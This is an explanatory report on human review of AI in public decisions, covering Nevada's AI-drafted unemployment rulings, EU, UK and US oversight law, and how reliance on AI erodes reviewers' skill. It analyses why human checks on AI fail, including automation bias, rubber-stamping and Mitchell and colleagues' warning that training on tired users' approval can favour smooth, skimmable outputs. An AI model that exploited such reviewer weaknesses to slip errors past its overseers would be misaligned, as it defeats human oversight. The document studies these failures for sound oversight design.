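# Human Checks on AI in Public Decisions, and What Reliance on AI Does to Professional and Student Skill

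## The case for human checks and the worry about lost skill

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement that lets people understand, question, correct or stop an AI system's outputs. Governments that use AI to help decide benefit claims, bail, inspections or exam results usually promise that a person will check the output first. Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, writes in the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this check is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US public agencies. It works only if the person notices errors, has the authority to act on them and has the skill to judge the case. Some researchers now argue that relying on AI weakens that skill or stops newcomers from gaining it.

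### An unemployment appeal in Nevada

When Nevada refuses someone unemployment benefits, that person can appeal. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. In 2026 the state's employment department, DETR, set out to add a Google-run AI tool to this process. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the hearing record and documents, looks up the relevant Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign.

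Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the department expects human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI the work takes from ten minutes to several hours, so the tool could save a lot of time on hard cases but little or none on easy ones. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, measured by whether state workers judged the rulings correct. At that rate, a referee reviewing 100 drafts would have to find about ten wrong ones, with nothing to indicate which they are.

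In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both faults. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up. An omitted document is harder to notice because the referee has to know the file already.

Nevada DETR's own account, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), says that referees "retain full authority and accountability for the final decision in every case". It also reports a cut of up to 75 percent in turnaround time, but the department was still testing the tool on old appeals in 2026, so that figure probably comes from trials. State senator Skip Daly doubts that the review will stay careful: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argues in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent,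 that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck in a process built for speed. Both are predictions, and neither critic gives figures on how often referees change a draft.

A mistake that gets past the referee may be hard to undo. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* carried a warning that a court may be unable to overturn a decision that rests on a fact the AI made up. Nevada's appeals tool is one of several AI projects in public benefits. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in food-benefit cases.

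### Why require a person at all

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons lawmakers might want a person involved in an automated decision. Some, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs, have little to do with accuracy. Four of the nine matter most for decisions like Nevada's.

The most obvious reason for human checks is to catch errors. Michigan once ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, which could explain some of the gap, and reviewers still let through many false accusations.

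A person can also deal with unusual cases. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate.

The person affected by a decision also has an interest in being heard and in being given reasons. Reasons help them decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. Some European lawyers go further and treat human involvement as a fundamental right based on human dignity.

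Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair when they have what Crootof and colleagues call "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the decision. A reviewer without those becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for an outcome they could not change while the people who designed and bought the system escape it.

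Only catching errors and handling unusual cases depend wholly on the reviewer's skill at spotting mistakes. A referee who never finds a fault in a draft can still listen to a claimant and sign the ruling. Referees do these things less well if they haven't understood the case, because the reasons they give are then made up afterwards to justify the ruling. But evidence that reviewers miss errors mainly weakens the case for human review as quality control, and some of the other reasons for it remain.

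### Terms

Oversight can mean three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as in Nevada. Under monitoring with power to intervene, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or correct it. In a review of overall results, someone examines many outputs together, for example to compare refusal rates between groups of claimants, and can have the system changed.

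*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time oversight" of single outputs from "systemic oversight" of aggregate results. Systemic oversight matters because some errors do not show in a single file. If a system refuses benefit claims from one group slightly too often, each refusal may look defensible, and even an excellent reviewer of individual cases will miss the pattern. Finding it requires statistical skill more than knowledge of benefit law.

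The other terms concern what reviewers do with AI advice and what happens to their skill. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a benefit appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A system that gives a score, recommendation or draft to a person who formally decides | The tool drafts a ruling for the referee |
| Override | A reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation | The referee turns a refusal into an award |
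| Overreliance | Accepting a wrong AI output that the person should have questioned | The referee signs a draft that cites the wrong law |
| Automation bias | The tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence | The referee skips the documents because the draft looks complete |
| Algorithm aversion | The tendency to reject good automated advice | After one bad draft, the referee rewrites sound ones |
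| Selective adherence | Following automated advice mainly when it fits what one already believes | A referee who distrusts claimants accepts the refusals and questions the awards |
| Cognitive offloading | Handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself | The referee leaves the legal research to the tool |
| Deskilling | Losing a skill one once had because a tool now does the work | An experienced referee can no longer write a difficult ruling alone |
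| Never-skilling | Failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the practice | A new referee has only ever edited drafts |
| Unassisted performance | How well a person does the task with the AI switched off | The accuracy of rulings that the referee writes from the file alone |

A high override rate does not show that checking works, because a referee who changes correct drafts makes the results worse.

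### The argument in six steps

The worry about lost skill connects to the case for human checks like this:

1. AI outputs can be wrong.
2. People must therefore check them.
3. Checking needs skill.
4. Skill needs practice.
5. Reliance on AI removes practice.
6. So reliance on AI weakens the check.

The loss of skill among students and trainees matters here because they will later do the checking. Nevada's experienced referees learned to write rulings before the tool existed. Nevada DETR also praises the tool as an aid for "onboarding" staff, so new referees could learn the job from the drafts they have to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that the tasks organisations are most likely to hand to AI are the ones that give junior staff experience.

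In a JMIR (a medical informatics journal) article on medical students, Liu and colleagues propose three ways in which never-skilling could happen. Because the AI supplies answers, students may never learn to reason their way to them. They may not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. They may also stop monitoring their own reasoning and so fail to notice when they are unsure. Liu and colleagues add that AI might build skill when it demands effort from the learner. *Questions on AI in education* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, adds the term "mis-skilling" for learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool.

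Never-skilling is also harder to detect than deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out, in discussing medical training, that deskilling shows up when people do worse on assessments they once passed, and that the remedy is in principle simply to bring back the practice. A person who never had the skill has no earlier score to measure a decline from, so researchers have to compare people who trained with AI against similar people who trained without it.

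### What evidence could confirm or refute each step

Audits can measure how often AI outputs are wrong by comparing them with answers that someone has worked out independently. Nevada's tests on old appeals come close to this, but state workers decide which rulings count as correct, so the accuracy figure depends on those workers' skill.

Insisting that people do the checking is partly a value judgement. Trials can compare the errors left after human review with those left after an alternative, such as a second automated check. If the alternative does better, accuracy is no longer a reason for people to review every case, but claimants still have an interest in a hearing.

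Researchers can test whether checking needs skill by giving the same flawed outputs to reviewers of different ability. If beginners with a checklist catch as many errors as experts, the argument fails at this step. Researchers can test whether skill needs practice by measuring people's skill before and after a period without practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that simulations or designed exercises may replace routine work as a source of practice.

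Work records can show whether reliance on AI removes practice. In Nevada, referees who still hold hearings probably keep their practice at questioning witnesses but lose practice at finding the law and writing reasons. How much skill they lose depends largely on whether correcting a draft exercises the same skill as writing one.

Testing whether reliance on AI erodes skill requires studies that follow people for years and compare their unassisted performance with that of similar people who do not use AI. The closest field evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics introduced AI, doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in procedures done without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this as contested early evidence, because the patients before and after differed and only nineteen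 doctors took part.

A reviewer may miss an error without having lost any skill. Gan and Gan distinguish between reviewers who defer to the tool, experts who have lost track of the current situation, and reviewers whose skill has declined. Testing people without the tool helps to tell these cases apart. A referee who overlooks a mistake in the tool's draft, but decides the same case correctly from the file alone, still has the skill but did not use it when checking the draft.

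### Two recent statements of the argument

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give the argument at length in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their position paper reviews other people's studies in support of a view and reports no new experiment. It focuses on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human direction.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". On their account, the user of an agent has to approve one action after another while plans, reasoning and results arrive faster than anyone can properly read them, so users tire and approve without looking. They also do less of the underlying work and lose the knowledge they would need to step in, and beginners may never gain it.

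They also describe a possible feedback loop beyond the six steps. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This reply works less well for Nevada's referees, who receive a finished document and can stop to read it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but reply that a reader needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong.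 A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

The points about speed and volume fit AI agents better than a single draft ruling. The point about lost practice carries over more easily to public decisions, but much of the evidence they cite for it concerns people who use AI to do a task, whereas the slogan is that overseeing itself erodes skill. A referee who reviews drafts and also writes some rulings unaided might lose very little. They allow for this by recommending regular work without AI, along with planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

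Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, reach a similar worry by a different route. They model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Let K be the staff's skill, G the checker's precision, and m the probability of missing an error while the checker works. Their central condition is

∂²m/∂K∂G > 0

More skill always lowers m, but under this condition it lowers m by less when the checker is more precise. Since practice costs money, an organisation with a better checker has less reason to pay for it. This result doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or biased. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because their expected costs are lower overall.

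In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8 percent of errors in normal operation and 75.0 percent when the checker first fails. With the most informative checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 percent. These numbers come from assumptions, and no one has measured them in a real organisation. The condition can also fail when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms, because skill and a better checker may then reinforce each other.

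In the model, retraining after a failure closes most of the gap, but it takes time. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and a tenth of existing skill fades each period, skill fades three times before the training helps. An organisation must therefore start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill it needs.

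## What the law asks of a human reviewer

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation lets its reviewers' skill decline because practice costs money. A law that requires competent reviewers could change that decision. The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring them, although its most detailed duties do not apply yet. Its 2024 AI Act regulates the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions in which no person takes part. The UK has recently loosened its own version of the GDPR, and US federal agencies follow guidance from the White House budget office.

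### The AI Act's duties

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company or public body that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, from its online edition of the Act, lists five things that a provider must make possible for the person overseeing a high-risk system:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. A benefits officer would need to know, for instance, that a drafting tool sometimes misses documents.
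- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is a modest demand, since a person can know about the bias and still accept a wrong draft.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. An officer who sees a fraud score of 80 should know whether it means an 80 percent chance of fraud or only a high place in a ranking.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation.
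- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar. This matters more for a system that acts on its own than for a draft that waits for a signature.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for AI that uses biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

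The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human review to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and neither requires reviewers to practise without the system. The wording of Article 26 suggests that reviewers must stay competent for as long as they do the job, but there is no test for this.

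Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, criticise how the Act divides oversight between provider and deployer. The provider chooses the oversight measures before the sale, when it may know little about the office that will use the system. The deployer knows the office but mostly carries out the provider's choices. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn from deployers that way, but Corrêa and colleagues want the two to design the oversight together before first use.

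These duties apply only to high-risk systems, most of which the Act lists by purpose in an annex. In education, the list includes AI that decides admissions, marks students' work, assigns students to a level of education or monitors exams for cheating. It also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a European counterpart of Nevada's appeals tool would probably count as high-risk. A tool that does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, can fall outside the list.

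### The delay and the weaker literacy duty

The five duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them without changing their content (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits, admissions or marking | 2 December 2027 |
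| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use when the duties began | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row matters for public decisions because a benefits office that installs a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the changes.

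The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied to all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had been required to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers justified the change mainly by the burden on smaller companies, but it also applies to large public authorities. For a benefits officer who reviews AI output, the firmer requirement is now in Article 26, which does not yet apply.

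### Decisions with no real human involvement

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

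Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human sign-off were enough to avoid it, an organisation could just pay someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidance, where they wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

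In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for how likely that person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

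By the same reasoning, a public authority cannot assume that an official's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A decision may fall outside Article 22 if officials weigh the score against other evidence, but the judgment does not specify how much independent assessment is enough. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as requiring human involvement that can influence the outcome. They also cite an earlier ruling on air passenger screening, in which the Court required governments to give the officials who review matches "clear and precise rules".

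How often officials agree with the system is a poor test of how carefully they review its decisions. When the system is accurate, both careful reviewers and those who never open the file will agree with it nearly every time.

### The UK's newer rules

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

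The new regime permits more automation than the old one. An organisation can generally make significant decisions without human involvement if it offers the safeguards in Article 22C. These require it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

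A claimant who is refused a benefit is entitled to the Article 22C safeguards if an official only signed the refusal, but not if the official reviewed it properly, since a person then took part in the decision. The claimant usually can't tell which happened.

### The duty to inquire

UK public law offers a second route, even when an official has clearly made the final decision. In 1976 the education secretary ordered a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the minister. Public decision-makers have a duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding, and it is named after this case, which was reported in 1977.

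An official who signs an AI recommendation without asking what it is based on has arguably failed in that duty. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the Tameside principle to the data behind such systems. An authority that cannot explain where the key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are, may struggle to defend its decision.

According to Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law*, a court might see a decision effectively made by a computer as unlawful delegation, because the law gave the power to someone else. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that an official with a range of options must not reduce them to accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. For example, a housing officer who could offer a smaller flat or a later date must keep those options open.

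The argument from Tameside is plausible, but courts have barely tested it. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has remarked that lawyers have given little attention to how AI affects this kind of judicial review. The standard is also low. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats the Tameside duty as part of the law on rationality, under which judges usually step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An official who spends ten minutes on the file might well meet that standard, even if a skilled colleague would have found the mistake.

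### US federal guidance

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its rules for "high-impact" AI apply when a system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so agencies can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, as they might under a law limited to solely automated decisions.

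Agencies must test these systems before deployment, write an impact assessment and monitor results. They must train and assess the staff who operate the AI so that staff can interpret and act on its output. They must also arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people harmed a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

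The memorandum binds only federal agencies. Nevada's unemployment department is a state agency, so the referees who sign AI-drafted rulings there are subject instead to state law and any requirements the department sets.

### Green's objections

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, asked whether rules of this kind can work. Green searched recent legislation, academic literature, news stories and vendors' material, and found 41 documents that dealt with human oversight of public-sector algorithms. These included laws and bills, official guidance, and documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the US, for criminal justice and child welfare. Green then read the documents and grouped them by central principle.

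Twenty of the policies in the sample restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed human discretion. A Canadian directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of those defined it precisely. The sample was not random, so the counts are a better guide to which kinds of rule exist than to how common each kind is. The sample includes the Commission's proposal for the AI Act but predates the final Act.

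Green first objects that people cannot do what these rules expect of them. Citing other researchers' studies, Green argues that people accept wrong advice, reject good advice and often trust a system more when it provides an explanation, even if the explanation is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. But Green acknowledges that staff who used the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

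The second objection, which would hold even if reviewers were excellent, is that a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that it should have improved or rejected. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score is not allowed to affect a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the doubts about its accuracy still need an answer.

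A promise of human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96 percent of the time.

### Evidence before use

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify both the system and the human oversight before it uses either, and doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms alone.

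In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer would depend on how reliable the algorithm has proved and how much individual discretion the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could largely make decisions that need little discretion, and an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the cases between, people would decide by default, and the algorithm would be used only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

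The agency must also show that its reviewers can do the job. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because such experiments are cheap and quick, and then with the officials who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the system. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

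This would fill a gap, since Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithm together before deployment. Article 14 doesn't clearly require it either. But officials who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they would under a normal workload, and a test before launch cannot detect skill loss that develops over several years of use. The later monitoring would have to measure how officials perform without the algorithm to detect that loss.

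### What a formal duty is still good for

The usual reply to Green is that a legal duty is useful even when it prevents few errors. An AI system cannot be liable, and Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight duties make it easier to hold legally responsible a person or organisation that can compensate victims and has reason to fear the consequences of a bad decision. The duties also give people grounds to challenge decisions. Someone refused a benefit can argue that no one really reviewed the case, that the official made no proper inquiries or, once Article 26 applies, that the authority assigned the review to someone without the training or power to do it.

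That last argument partly addresses Green's worry about blame, because it concerns the authority's choices, not the individual reviewer's mistake. But Corrêa and colleagues share some of that worry, because they think the Act includes too little about how organisations should arrange oversight and so risks placing too much on the appointed reviewer, "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

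An appeal comes after the harm, and many people don't have the means or knowledge to bring one. Green raises the same practical difficulty about the right to human intervention.

 The value of a formal duty therefore depends heavily on whether claimants learn how the review took place.

### The conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that watches over how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) offers no legal interpretation, but it is more specific than the statutes about what a reviewer needs. It takes four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues:

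1. The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
2. The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
3. The reviewer has agency, meaning real freedom to override when that is right.
4. The reviewer has "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risk and treating people fairly.

Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two conditions fairly well and the third at least formally. Formal authority can mean little in practice. In Poland, employment advisers could override a system that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Neither article clearly covers the fourth condition, which depends largely on the employer. Staff who must meet speed targets have a reason to approve whatever they receive, as happened in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme. A European Commission experiment found that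 reviewers were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones.

The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. This advice fits the reasoning in SCHUFA, and it puts the burden on the organisation to show that its reviewers add something.

Much of the other advice is about working conditions. Reviewers need enough time, protection from punishment for overriding the system, and training that includes examples of its failures. Where time allows, reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the system's. This keeps them practising the underlying task and lets auditors see how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind.

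A second reviewer can help too, especially one who doesn't know what the first decided. Airports already use planted errors of the kind Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They insert fictional threats into X-ray images and tell screeners immediately whether they caught them. Checking only a sample of decisions is cheaper, but it usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and claimants outside the sample get no review.

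## Theory: why checking fails and unused skills fade

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that a competent, attentive person will find the errors that matter. Engineers once assumed much the same about the people who supervise chemical plants and cockpits, but psychologists who studied that work came to doubt it. They argued that supervising a reliable machine dulls attention and erodes the skill needed to step in.

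### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes how the designer of an automated plant regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. But the designer can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because fine control fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around its target. An expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. Operators also take over just when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

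Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argues that people develop working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and were still "riding on their skills". Later generations would not have those skills. Nevada's experienced referees resemble that first generation.

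An operator also needs to understand what the plant is doing now. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out. A referee who has held the hearing already understands the case, but a reviewer who receives only a file and a draft has to gain that understanding, perhaps in ten minutes.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even motivated people cannot monitor a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an official who must tick a box before signing can do so without paying attention to what it confirms.

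Bainbridge's most basic objection is that the monitor has "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow every calculation at the computer's speed, so can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It makes little sense to rely on human judgement to approve a decision if that judgement was too poor to make it.

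The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, work on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. Bainbridge also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The fictional threats in airport X-rays partly avoid this problem, since screeners learn at once that the threat was planted.

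*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by examples, and some of it applies less well to office work. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A referee can reread a document or ask a colleague, which an operator with seconds to stabilise a reactor cannot do. But the argument about lost practice does not depend on time pressure.

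### Why people miss rare errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and explained the results by how people allocate their attention. They use "complacency" to mean monitoring a system less closely than it requires. It appears mainly when people have several tasks at once, because the other tasks compete with monitoring for their attention. Someone with a queue of files and a reliable tool will tend to focus on other work, because the tool rarely seems to need attention.

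Automation bias has a similar cause in their account. People may not look at contrary evidence, or may look without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems among experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them.

Experience can make checking worse, because each time a reviewer skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping seems more reasonable. If the tool is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer may skip dozens of checks before one would have mattered, and may never learn of the error they missed. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of simple connected units that learn. The simulation reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the finding that handing control back to the operator from time to time helps.

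People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have no machine to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images, as baggage screeners do. People missed about 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Some of this is sensible, because a warning sign is weaker evidence of an error when the tool is rarely wrong. Suppose a sign, such as a draft that never mentions the claimant's own statement, appears in 60 percent of wrong drafts and 5 percent of correct ones. If the tool is right 80 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 drafts the sign appears in 120 wrong ones and 40 correct ones, so three quarters of the drafts with the sign are wrong. If the tool is right 99 percent of the time, the sign appears in 6 wrong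 drafts and about 50 correct ones, so only about one in nine is wrong. A reviewer who rejected them all would do more harm than good.

A reviewer who sees the sign should open the file and look further. But at 99 percent accuracy, most of those searches find nothing, and a reviewer with a daily target will be tempted to stop searching.

### When review helps and when it harms

A little algebra shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let a be the share of the AI's outputs that are correct, d the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is

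a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The first part counts the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer fixes. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)d > af

If an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no files, a reviewer with d = 0.40 and f = 0.02 fixes 20 of the 50 errors and spoils 19 of the 950 correct outputs, leaving 951 files right. If fading skill cuts d to 0.30 and f stays the same, the reviewer fixes 15 errors and adds 19, leaving 946 right, four fewer than without the review.

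The condition can be rearranged as d/f > a/(1 − a), so as the AI improves, the reviewer has to be better at telling errors from correct outputs. The table shows what share of correct outputs a reviewer who corrects 40 percent of errors can spoil before the review stops helping.

| AI accuracy | Errors in 1,000 files | Ratio of d to f needed | Break-even f when d is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 10% |
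| 90% | 100 | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 0.4% |

The calculation assumes that every file has one right answer, that the reviewer sees every file and that all mistakes are equally serious. The last assumption often fails. If the 15 errors the reviewer fixes are wrongful refusals that would leave people without income, and the 19 new errors are small overpayments, the review may well be worthwhile. An agency can allow for this by weighting each kind of error by seriousness before comparing the totals.

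The table also holds d at 40 percent as the AI improves, but the research on rare errors suggests that d will often fall. A more accurate system therefore leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix and often makes each one harder to catch.

Losing skill can lower f as well as d, because a reviewer who feels less sure may intervene less. With d = 0.30 and f = 0.01, the reviewer fixes 15 errors and adds about 10, a better result than the more skilled reviewer's. Someone who approves everything has d and f of zero and leaves accuracy at 95 percent. That check is worthless as quality control, but an active reviewer with poor judgement lowers accuracy. Later experiments measured overreliance and harmful overrides among people who check AI advice.

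### When the AI is better than the checker

If an AI makes better decisions than the person checking it, the check might seem to have no purpose. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) accept much of this argument in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the UK public sector. They recommend that organisations effectively bar staff from changing a system's outputs where it performs substantially better than people.

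The formula supports them in one case. Suppose a reviewer ignores the AI and decides each file correctly with probability h, whether or not the AI was right. Then d = h and f = 1 − h, so accuracy after review is h. Such a reviewer improves the results only if they are more accurate than the AI.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. Park's Korean news story *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (2026) gives the number of cases as 304 and reports that physicians without reference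 materials got 22 percent right. On emergency-department cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

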